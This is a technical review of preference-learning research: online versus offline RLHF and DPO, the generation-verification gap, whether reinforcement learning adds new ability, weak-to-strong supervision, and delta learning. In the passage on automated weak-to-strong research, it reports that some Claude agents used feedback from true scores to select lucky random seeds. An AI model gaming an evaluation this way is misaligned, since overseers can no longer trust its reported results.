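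The rest of the gain took these models past their demonstrators, which correcting the mismatch alone has done only briefly or by small margins. Reaching a higher level this way also requires a teacher that has already reached it. Thinking Machines trained a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it to teach a copy of the original model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 steps, but only because the first model had already learned what the copy was being taught.

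## Why scoring the model's own samples beats fitting the preferences directly

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that already performs well. RLHF replaces the teacher with a reward model, which only has to score answers. Developers can skip the reward model and fit the policy directly to the annotators' comparisons, as basic DPO does. This is offline training, because the policy learns from a fixed set of pairs. In online training, the policy generates new answers and learns from the reward model's scores.

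Both methods start from the same human judgements. Online training takes more compute but usually produces the better model, and explaining why is harder than it looks.

### A detour that should add nothing

A reward model learns what people prefer from the comparisons alone, and no annotator gives a new opinion when it scores a new answer. The data-processing inequality from information theory states that processing data can lose information about its source but cannot add any. Swamy and colleagues point out that a reward model can therefore at best preserve the information in the comparisons, and that samples from the policy add none.

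They also prove that under idealised conditions the two methods end at the same policy. DPO uses the policy itself as a scoring function. Leaving out the reference model for simplicity, the score of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities:

$$r_\pi(x, y) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

Suppose reward models and policies can express exactly the same scoring functions. Fitting either kind to the same comparisons then finds the same best function, so the reward model is $\hat r = \log \hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that offline training would have produced. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied outputs turns a reward into a policy proportional to $e^{\hat r}$:

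$$\frac{e^{\hat r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\hat r(x,y')}} = \frac{\hat\pi(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y'} \hat\pi(y' \mid x)} = \hat\pi(y \mid x)$$

Online training reaches the same policy as offline training, but less directly. A similar proof applies to DPO with a reference model. The result holds for any number of comparisons, but it assumes that training always reaches the exact optimum.

### Online training wins anyway

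Swamy and colleagues tested this on the Reddit summaries from OpenAI's 2020 study, using Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Each policy and reward model started from the same SFT model and was trained on the same roughly 93,000 comparisons. Both methods used the same optimiser, DPO. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. The policy generated all these summaries before training, so "online" here means a single round of fresh samples.

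GPT-4o compared the resulting summaries on 600 test posts. Online training from the SFT model had a win rate roughly 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline training. The gap stayed about the same when the team used only a fraction of the comparisons.

The number of training steps cannot explain this, because it was the same for both. A round of online training also improved a model that had already finished offline DPO more than a second pass over the original pairs did. To check that the online models were not just exploiting GPT-4o's biases, the team computed the training objective itself, which rewards fitting the human comparisons while staying close to the reference model, and found that adding online training improved it too.

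### Explanations that fall short

A common explanation is that a model learns more from feedback on answers it would write itself. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) reached this conclusion in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* after testing several alternatives. Swamy and colleagues object that the feedback comes from a reward model fitted to the old comparisons, and that the best policy for that reward model could in principle be computed without sampling. This is an argument about information, and they ran no experiment to support it. Real text has far too many possible answers for anyone to do that computation, so sampling could still help in practice.

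Another possibility is that offline training fails to keep the policy close to the reference model. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the comparisons cover only A and B. For a given reference model, DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 75, 25 and 0 per cent therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 60, 20 and 20 per cent, so the loss does not discourage the policy from writing C, which no annotator has seen. In online training, the policy would sample C and incur the KL penalty for it.

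Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs comparison data covering every answer a policy might produce, while online training only needs coverage near the reference model. They then added a KL penalty to DPO, calculated on unscored samples from the model itself. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate on Reddit summaries rose from 42.2 to 46.4 per cent for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent for one twice as large. Standard online RLHF still achieved better results.

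Keeping the policy close to the reference therefore seems to explain part of the gap. Swamy and colleagues argue that it cannot explain the whole gap, partly because they used the same penalty in both methods. That reason is weaker than it sounds, because DPO applies its penalty only to answers in its training pairs, and the pairs differed between the two methods.

Offline training might also be a harder optimisation problem. Both methods use the same optimiser and loss, so they differ only in their data. Redundant data can sometimes make a solution easier to find, just as extra filled-in squares make a sudoku easier even if it already has only one solution. To test whether more redundancy helps, the team nearly tripled the online training set by adding prompts from the SFT data. The win rate barely changed, though the original online set may already have provided any benefit from redundancy.

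Perhaps reward models make better use of varied comparisons than policies do. A reward model for a maze only has to learn that people prefer routes that reach the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to learn the right direction in every square. To test this, the team built a narrow dataset in which the SFT model wrote both summaries in each pair and GPT-4o picked the winner. Online training still improved the finished DPO model, which counts against this explanation.

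In the same experiment, online training that started from the SFT model only roughly matched offline DPO, so its usual advantage disappeared. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the reward model was just relabelling the SFT model's summaries with an imitation of GPT-4o's judgments. But the result also fits the view of Tang and colleagues that offline training loses its disadvantage once the offline pairs come from the model itself.

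The last possible explanation is that reward models score unfamiliar answers more accurately than policies do. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that online training helps most when the best answers are ones the reference model rarely writes. In the summarisation experiments, separate reward models picked better summaries in best-of-n than scores derived from a policy. However, they were also more accurate on held-out comparisons of familiar kinds of answers, and the methods ranked in the same order on both tests as $n$ grew. Their advantage on unfamiliar answers may therefore come from being more accurate in general. That would not explain why a reward model learns more from the same comparisons than a policy that starts from the same network.

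### Judging as the easier thing to learn

Swamy and colleagues propose that the advantage comes from the generation-verification gap. In many tasks, the scoring rule is fairly simple, but the behaviour that scores well is complicated. A reward model and a policy of the same size may be able to represent the same functions, but neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the reward model can learn a roughly correct rule from a limited number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that does well under that rule. Offline training has to search among all policies, including many not optimal for any simple rule.

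The difficulty for DPO is that it has to judge an answer token by token. The value of a token depends on everything that could come after it. If $r$ is the score of a complete answer, the value of choosing token $y_t$ is

$$Q(x, y_{\le t}) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } y_{\le t}} e^{r(x, y)}$$

where the sum covers every possible way to finish the answer. Suppose a good summary has to mention how the story ended. A reader can check this by looking at the finished summary. A writer has to plan from the first few words so that there is room left for the ending. DPO tries to learn $Q$ directly from comparisons, which amounts to learning how to write. Online training learns $r$ from the comparisons and leaves the harder step from $r$ to $Q$ to reinforcement learning, where it can produce as many samples as it needs.

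This also explains how the theorem can be true and still fail to predict what happens. The two forms may represent the same set of functions, but the function that is easy to learn in one is hard to learn in the other. Swamy and colleagues prove that offline training would match online training if it could be restricted to policies that are optimal for simple rewards. They know of no practical way to impose this restriction except by training a reward model first.

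Some direct evidence suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose among the policy's summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better than the same-size model.

### Two predictions

If the explanation is right, the advantage of online training should disappear when judging is no easier than writing. The team first tested this by limiting the models to two-word summaries, which made writing easier because there was almost nothing to plan. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs and judged the results on 6,000 posts. Online training improved the offline model by only about 1 percentage point.

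They also made the judging harder by replacing preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a particular human-written summary. To score summaries correctly, a reward model would have to learn the human summary for each post, and a policy that learned the same summary could just output it. Online training did not improve the score, but another pass of offline training raised it slightly, so the model had not reached its limit.

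Both predictions came true, but other explanations also predict these results. Exposure bias can hardly develop over two words, so the correction view also predicts a small gain. With ROUGE-L, no reward model can determine the human summaries of posts outside its training data, so its scores on those posts must be unreliable. Online training with an unreliable reward should fail under almost any account.

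If the hypothesis is right, a policy should also be able to learn everything it needs directly when given enough comparisons, and the gap should close. In the experiments, the gap showed no sign of closing with the full dataset, which Swamy and colleagues attribute to the dataset still being far too small.

The evidence is also narrow. It comes mostly from one task, with summaries of at most 53 tokens, and GPT-4o replaced human judges in nearly all the comparisons of finished models. If the explanation is right, the gap should be larger on longer tasks that need more planning.

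### Judging well without writing well

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) agree that scores derived from a policy are often less accurate than those of a separate reward model. But they reject this account's explanation that the policy does worse because it has to learn to write good answers in order to recognise them.

Their proof uses the DPO scoring rule, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. A policy can score every correct answer higher than every wrong one by a margin $\delta$ while its chance of writing a correct answer grows by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 148. If the reference model is right once in a million attempts, a policy that ranks all correct answers above all wrong ones may still be right only once in about 6,700.

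They demonstrated this with a puzzle that is easy to check but hard to solve: finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. A 1-billion-parameter policy trained on pairs of valid and invalid routes picked the valid one 99.3 per cent of the time on new networks, compared with 98.0 per cent for a separate reward model. But the policy generated no valid routes itself.

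Razin and colleagues attribute the usual accuracy gap between policies and separate reward models to wording. A policy's score for an answer depends on the specific tokens, so raising it may leave the score of a paraphrase unchanged or lower it. A separate reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which is similar for both versions. In their tests, reward models did better than policies on paraphrased or translated answers, but policies did as well or better when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code.

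This undermines one argument for the generation-verification explanation, but not its main idea. If a policy can rank answers almost perfectly and still be unable to write a good one, then fitting comparisons does little to teach writing. Turning the judgement into better text takes a further step, which in online training is reinforcement learning.

Whether the separate reward model helps also depends on how good it is. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analysed cases where a network is too limited to represent the ideal solution. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the reward model is too limited, the order reverses. Their example of unequal capacity is InstructGPT, which used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for a policy with 175 billion.

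They also show how a simple reward can save data. Suppose the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, and there are $n$ comparisons. In their example, DPO's error is at least of the order of $d/n$, while a reward model that looks for a small set of relevant features can reduce its error to about

$$\frac{k \log d}{n}$$

With 4,096 features of which 10 matter, $k \log d$ is about 83, so the reward model needs roughly one fiftieth as many comparisons as fitting the preferences directly, ignoring constants. The example is artificial, but it shows how much less data a simple rule can take to learn. With another common method for finding the relevant features, the guaranteed error shrinks only with $1/\sqrt{n}$, and the proven advantage disappears with enough data.

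### How fresh the samples need to be

Other experiments suggest that fresh samples themselves improve results. Tang and colleagues trained models on four preference datasets, using a large preference model in place of human judges. They compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, so that neither method could do better just by changing the model more. Online training did better on all four datasets.

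They then saved every pair of answers from an online run, along with its label, and used these pairs for offline training. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. When the order was random, the results were hardly better than ordinary offline training, except on a dataset of chatbot conversations. The data and labels were identical, so neither the information in the pairs nor their variety can explain the difference. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which suggests that the answers need to come from roughly the current policy.

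Better answers didn't help either. When both answers in each pair came from the fully trained online model, offline training only slightly improved on the SFT model. It worked better if at least one of the two answers came from the SFT model, where training starts.

The offline models also became better than the online ones at judging answers, at least on the original dataset. They picked the preferred answer 60 to 70 per cent of the time, while the online models did so at most 50 per cent of the time. Yet the online models wrote better answers. As with the route puzzles, being better at ranking answers did not make the models better at writing them.

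Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the model wrote new answers during training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model separately on mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and on following instructions, where a reward model scored them. The last row of the table shows GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average score of a group of answers. Math500 figures are percentages of correct answers, and GPT-4 judged the other two tests.

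| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, new answers every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 |
| DPO, new answers at every update | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 |

Generating new answers every 100 updates was enough to reach 58.9 per cent in mathematics, so fully online training was unnecessary. But training only on answers from the starting model gave much worse results, especially in following instructions.

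In this study, offline DPO also learned from the model's own answers, ranked by the same scorer. Both methods could therefore use the generation-verification gap, and the remaining difference came from refreshing the samples. The scorer being easier to learn than a policy explains why one round of sampling helps, but doesn't fully explain why later rounds help again.

Tajwar and colleagues suggest that scoring the model's own samples helps because a policy starts to write good answers that were rare at the beginning as it improves, and new samples let training reinforce them. Offline training can work well without new samples if good answers are already common under the reference model. They also found a separate benefit in actively lowering the probability of bad answers, which DPO does even offline but SFT on the preferred answers does not.

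### New ability or better selection?

At its exact optimum, RLHF only changes how often a model gives answers it could already produce. Real training only approximates that optimum, and researchers have tried to measure whether it teaches a model anything more. Most of this work studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check thousands of answers.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, started the debate. They compared models before and after this training by a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$,

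$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent. Its average pass@1 is 15.5 per cent. With 256 attempts, it will almost certainly solve the easier problem and has a 92 per cent chance of solving the harder one, so its average pass@256 is 96 per cent. If training raises the easier problem's success rate to 90 per cent and reduces the harder one's to zero, pass@1 rises to 45 per cent and pass@256 falls to 50 per cent.

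Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as $k$ grew into the tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more problems on one mathematics benchmark before training than after it. The original models also gave high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that they could already produce those solutions.

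With so many attempts, a model can reach the right answer by luck, so the team read the reasoning behind rare successes. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest school arithmetic problems it solved. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, increased the number of problems a model could solve.

Later work disputes what the falling curves mean. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that it had initially failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve others. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even as the model learns to solve new ones. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the original model's level on difficult benchmarks.

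*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) finds a similar tradeoff, in which learning hard problems extends what the model can solve but makes it forget easier ones. It also finds that the network's internal representations barely change, so most of the improvement goes to problems that were already easy. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) likewise attributes gains in arithmetic to changes in output probabilities rather than in how the network represents errors. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), problems that a model rarely solves are most at risk, because a small batch of samples may contain no correct solution to reinforce.

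GRPO, the usual training algorithm, makes this worse. If every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the group's average, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They fine-tuned models on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near the limit of what the models could solve, then applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the original models, whereas ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. Part of this gain is distillation, because a teacher supplied some solutions.

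The distinction between selection and new ability is also less clear for long problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves individual steps, which the model can then combine into solutions it could not reach before. If a model gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, and the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is only 0.02 per cent. If practice on shorter problems raises its success rate on each step to 90 per cent, a single attempt at the whole problem succeeds 12 per cent of the time, so the complete solution is new in practice even though the model could already do each step.

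Unlike automatic checks, annotators can say which of two failed attempts is better, so a reward model can still guide a policy when no answer is fully right. That should make it easier to progress towards answers the model could not write at first. But a reward model makes mistakes, and the KL penalty that guards against them keeps the policy near its starting point. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes online preference training as "reshaping rather than broad support expansion". This description is based on how the method works, and nobody has measured the effect as directly as for mathematics. To calculate pass@256 for essays, someone would have to decide reliably whether any of 256 essays was good enough.

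### The original question with a third explanation

The generation-verification gap doesn't clearly support either side of the original dispute. Online and offline training use the same human comparisons, so the 10 to 12 point difference between them cannot come from extra information in human judgement. It shows that how a model learns from comparisons can matter as much as their content. But the difference by itself doesn't place either model above or below the demonstrators, because it only compares two ways of using the same information.

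Some of the advantage comes from correcting distribution shift, though a different kind from exposure bias. Offline training uses answers that the current policy may no longer write, and it doesn't constrain the policy on the answers it does write. In experiments by Song and colleagues, adding a KL penalty on the model's own samples recovered 4 to 6 points. That would be between a third and three fifths of a gap of 10 to 12 points. The comparison is rough, because Swamy and colleagues tuned their offline models more carefully, and the penalty might have helped those models less.

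Selection can also take a model past its average demonstrator by making its rare good answers common, without teaching it a new skill. In that case, the sceptic is right that the model already had the ability, but imitation alone would not have made it reliable, as the developers claim.

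## Experiments with supervisors weaker than the model

It is hard to show that a model outperforms its human supervisors, because the supervisors may not know the right answers. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a small language model as the supervisor and a larger one as the student. They pick tasks with known answers, hide those answers from the student, and check whether the student does better than its supervisor.

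### The design and its yardstick

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced this design at OpenAI. They fine-tune a small model on correct answers, which makes it a competent but fallible supervisor. The supervisor labels a fresh set of examples, and a larger pretrained model trains on these labels, mistakes included. A second copy of the larger model trains on the correct answers instead, which gives a ceiling. The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

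$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 70 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent, the PGR is $(70-60)/(80-60) = 0.5$, or 50 per cent. A student that copies its supervisor exactly has a PGR of zero. A student with a PGR of 100 per cent performs only as well as it would have if trained on correct labels. If people wrote those labels, a PGR of 100 per cent does not mean that the student is better than people.

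The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute differed by a factor of up to ten million. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review, students recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even when the supervisor was far smaller, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, where the task was to find the best first move, students recovered over 40 per cent of the gap when student and supervisor were close in size, but almost none with the smallest supervisors.

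In these tasks, the student outputs a single label or move, so it has almost no text of its own to continue. Exposure bias therefore can't explain why it beats its supervisor.

The third task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, using the comparisons that trained ChatGPT's reward models. Students usually recovered about 10 per cent of the gap, and almost never more than 20 per cent, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student.

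This is the most relevant result for RLHF, because human judgement reaches the policy through the reward model. If the supervisor predicts people's choices correctly 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 75 per cent, a PGR of 10 per cent gives a reward model that is right 61.5 per cent of the time. A policy trained on it would learn from judgement hardly better than the supervisor's. Burns and colleagues conclude that plain RLHF will probably scale poorly to models that outperform people. They did not run the reinforcement learning stage, so they could not see whether a policy would exploit the reward model's remaining errors.

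### Why the student does not copy every mistake

Burns and colleagues note that a student model with unlimited data would learn to copy its supervisor's labels perfectly and so perform no better than the supervisor. The students in their experiments did better because they failed to reproduce some of their supervisors' mistakes. Larger students repeated their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them.

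A likely explanation is that pretraining had already taught the student most of what it needed, and the weak labels only indicated which task to do. On many of the language tasks, the largest models did about as well with five correct examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning on correct labels. This fits the elicitation view of post-training.

Too much training on weak labels can undo some of the benefit. In reward modelling with a large gap between supervisor and student, the student often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the data. Stopping when the student performed best would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modelling and about 15 on the language tasks, but finding that point requires the correct answers.

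Some methods help the student avoid copying its supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. In chess, training a series of increasingly large models, each supervising the next, improved results. In reward modelling, first training the student to predict the text of the answers without the preferences added 10 to 20 points to PGR. No method worked on all three kinds of task.

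Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly when a student wins, for a simple student that fits the labels as closely as a fixed set of features allows. The supervisor's error has one part that these features can express, $e_\parallel$, and one part that they cannot, $e_\perp$. The student absorbs the first part and filters out the second. With a single supervisor, the mean squared errors are

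$$\text{supervisor: } \|e_\parallel\|^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2, \qquad \text{student: } A + \|e_\parallel\|^2$$

where $A$ is the error the student would make even with correct labels. The student wins if $\|e_\perp\|^2$ is larger than $A$. Suppose $A = 2$ and the two parts of the supervisor's error are 1 and 4, for a total of 5. If the student can express only the smaller part, its error is 3. If it can express only the larger part, its error is 6, and it does worse than the supervisor. The supervisor is equally accurate in both cases.

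Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data cannot be used to determine whether a student beats a given supervisor. They construct two situations with the same labels and the same student predictions, yet the student beats the supervisor in one and loses to it in the other. Telling the two apart requires some correct labels. A developer therefore cannot use the pattern of agreement between a model and its annotators to establish that the model has surpassed them, at least without further assumptions about their errors.

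Unlike these simple students, large language models can learn almost any error with enough training. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a theoretical paper from 2025, therefore recommends an accurate, well-calibrated supervisor and limited training on its labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its framework, training on weak labels does not converge on the right answer even with unlimited data, because the supervisor's bias remains.

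Discarding incorrect labels can also leave the student without good hard questions to learn from. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) describes a method that improves both the labels and the questions, and reports recovering up to 100 per cent of the gap in mathematics for some models. Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, train a classifier to recognise questions the student can already answer, and use the student's own labels for those. Both methods reduce the student's dependence on its supervisor.

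### Reward models since 2023

Later experiments with public data produced larger gains in reward modelling, but not reliably. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained students with 8 billion parameters on preference labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion, using six datasets and two model families. With simple training on the weak labels, the student beat its supervisor on test data similar to the training data in nine of the twelve cases. All three failures were in the Qwen family.

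PGR can be misleading in these experiments. A Qwen student on one dataset had a PGR of 173 per cent but improved on its supervisor by only 0.45 percentage points. The ratio was large because the supervisor was just 0.26 points below the ceiling. The raw changes on familiar data ranged from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 4.9.

Le and colleagues then tested the reward models on other preference datasets, where prompts, styles and annotators' instructions differed. Some students that had done well on familiar data lost most of their advantage. With simple training, students averaged 1 point below the ceiling model on familiar data and 6.4 points below a comparable ceiling on unfamiliar data. Weak labels explain only about 1.2 points of the 6.4-point gap. Most of the loss comes from the change of dataset, since a reward model trained on correct labels also transfers badly. Keeping the student's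 internal representations close to those of the pretrained model improved transfer in many cases but did not guarantee it.

Labels from a weak model can be more useful than the human labels it learned from. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on 30 per cent of a set of human preferences and then relabelled the rest. Larger models trained on its labels beat an SFT baseline 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 53.9 per cent for models trained on the human labels. Giving more weight to confident labels raised the win rate to 56.6 per cent. The weak model's labels may work better because they average out the noise in individual human choices. However, a preference model rather than people judged the answers, and a gain of 2 or 3 points on such a test is small.

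In 2026, Anthropic had a team of AI agents work on training with weak preference labels. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that two human researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 23 per cent. Nine Claude agents reached 97 per cent after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

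One of the agents' best methods, with a PGR of 93 per cent, searches the student's internal activations for a signal that separates good answers from bad ones. It gives more weight to weak labels that agree with this signal, then rewards the student for choosing the same answer when the order of the two answers is swapped. Most of the extra accuracy therefore probably comes from information already in the student.

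A developer could not count on getting the 97 per cent elsewhere. The agents could submit unlimited attempts and receive the true PGR each time, so the correct labels guided their search even though they never saw them. Some agents used these scores to pick out lucky random seeds. The best method carried over to mathematics and programming, but another failed on programming. The team also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, where it improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

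### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

In these experiments, the supervisor judges answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) instead had weak models write both answers in a preference pair. They propose that a model can improve by learning the difference in quality (the delta) between the two, even if it could already write a better answer than either.

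They first tested this with a property that is easy to count, the number of sections with bold headings in an answer. They trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on answers with different numbers of these sections. Before this training, the model wrote an average of 5.9 per answer.

| Training | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Sections written afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 sections | none | 24.6 |
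| SFT | 3 sections | none | 4.4 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 2 sections | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 sections | 3 sections | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 sections | 3 sections | 1.1 |

Training the model to imitate the three-section answers reduced the number of sections it wrote towards three. Training it to prefer three-section answers to two-section ones raised the number far above three, and above the model's starting point. The controls in the last two rows rule out a general effect of DPO as the cause of this increase.

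The same result also shows that a model can overshoot. After training on pairs that ranked three sections above two, the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The pairs contained no information about how many sections would be too many. If readers wanted eight, the model would have gone past that and produced something useless. A fixed set of weak pairs cannot show where to stop, but a developer can limit the overshoot with a stronger KL penalty or with new comparisons that include the overshooting answers.

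Geng and colleagues took a public preference dataset and removed answers from models about as good as Llama 3 or better. DPO on the remaining pairs raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5, whereas SFT on the preferred answers from those pairs lowered it to 56.1. They also paired the model's own answers with those of a smaller model from the same family. Training the model to prefer its own answers raised the average to 64.3, and training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered it to 63.2.

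They then tried to replace the preference data for Tülu 3, an open model. Large models had written the original answers, and GPT-4o had ranked them. In the new data, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters wrote every preferred answer and one with 1.5 billion wrote every rejected answer, with no ranking step. They trained Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model on these pairs.

| Model | Following instructions | School arithmetic | Competition mathematics | Average of 11 benchmarks |
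|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, which wrote the preferred answers | 64.0 | 77.7 | 63.1 | 57.5 |
| Student before DPO | 71.3 | 76.0 | 31.2 | 57.2 |
| Student after DPO on the weak pairs | 78.6 | 83.4 | 42.6 | 63.4 |
| Student after DPO on the Tülu 3 data | 80.4 | 84.2 | 42.6 | 63.0 |

Training on preference pairs from weak models worked as well as training on the expensive data. In following instructions, the student was already better than the model that wrote the preferred answers, and it still gained 7 points. In competition mathematics, the small Qwen model was twice as accurate as the student, so the student may simply have learned from a better teacher. School arithmetic is a clearer case. The pairs came from two small Llama models, the better of which scored 75.7, just below the student's 76.0, and training raised the student's score to 81.5.

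Other models wrote all of this text, so the student never trained on its own answers. Reduced exposure bias is therefore unlikely to explain the gains. Training the student to imitate the same preferred answers improved it only when a stronger model had written them.

### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues prove that this can work in logistic regression, where a model answers yes or no depending on which side of a plane the input lies. Each model is a direction $\theta$ in $d$-dimensional space, and the correct rule is $\theta^*$. If inputs are equally likely in every direction, a model's error rate is its angle from $\theta^*$ divided by 180 degrees. A student that is 80 per cent accurate is therefore 36 degrees off, and teachers that are 70 and 60 per cent accurate are 54 and 72 degrees off.

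Training makes the better teacher's answer more probable and the worse teacher's less probable. Where the teachers agree, the two effects cancel. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

where $\theta_c$ is the better teacher and $\theta_r$ the worse. Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ be the cosines of the angles between $\theta^*$ and the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. The part of $v$ that points towards the correct rule is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r = 0.59 - 0.31 = 0.28$. This is positive even though the student is better than both teachers.

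The rest of $v$ could still do harm by reinforcing the student's own mistakes. Write $u$ and $v_\perp$ for the parts of the student's direction and of $v$ that are at right angles to $\theta^*$. A small step improves the student if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 \langle u, v_\perp \rangle > 0$$

The first term is about 0.096 here. The second is usually close to zero in many dimensions, because unrelated directions are nearly at right angles. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 per cent of such teacher pairs improve the student.

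The theorem guarantees an improvement but not a large one. In this example, if all three models make unrelated errors, stopping training at the best point raises the student's accuracy from 80 to only about 80.2 per cent. Training past that point lowers its accuracy, and in the limit the student follows $v$ alone and is right about 57 per cent of the time, less often than either teacher.

However, if the two teachers make the same kind of mistakes, these cancel in the difference, and the same geometry then allows an accuracy of about 87 per cent. Shared mistakes help here, although they would ruin a majority vote. This may be one reason why pairs of models from the same family work well.

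### When the difference misleads

Two models also differ in ways that have nothing to do with quality, and these differences do not cancel. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how much a stylistic habit gives away. If the larger model shows the habit in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the smaller one in a share $p_r$, someone who looks only at that habit can pick the preferred answer with accuracy

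$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose two models supply equal numbers of answers, and one uses bullet points in 70 per cent of its answers while the other uses them in 30 per cent. An answer with bullet points then has a 70 per cent chance of coming from the first model. The student can lower its loss by learning to write bullet points, and more data from the same two models does not remove this shortcut.

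Curci and colleagues trained a small model, OLMo 2 1B, on its original data, and its average score rose by 4.80 points. Many models had written the answers in that data, and a judge had ranked them. Training on data from single pairs of models instead lowered the score by 0.14 points on average. Using more models to write the answers made up part of the difference for most students, even without a judge. Geng and colleagues had raised the score of the larger OLMo 2 7B by 5 points with a single pair, so the method evidently works for some students and fails for others. Curci and colleagues also note that the developers of Olmo 3 used delta learning and found that it complemented judged data.

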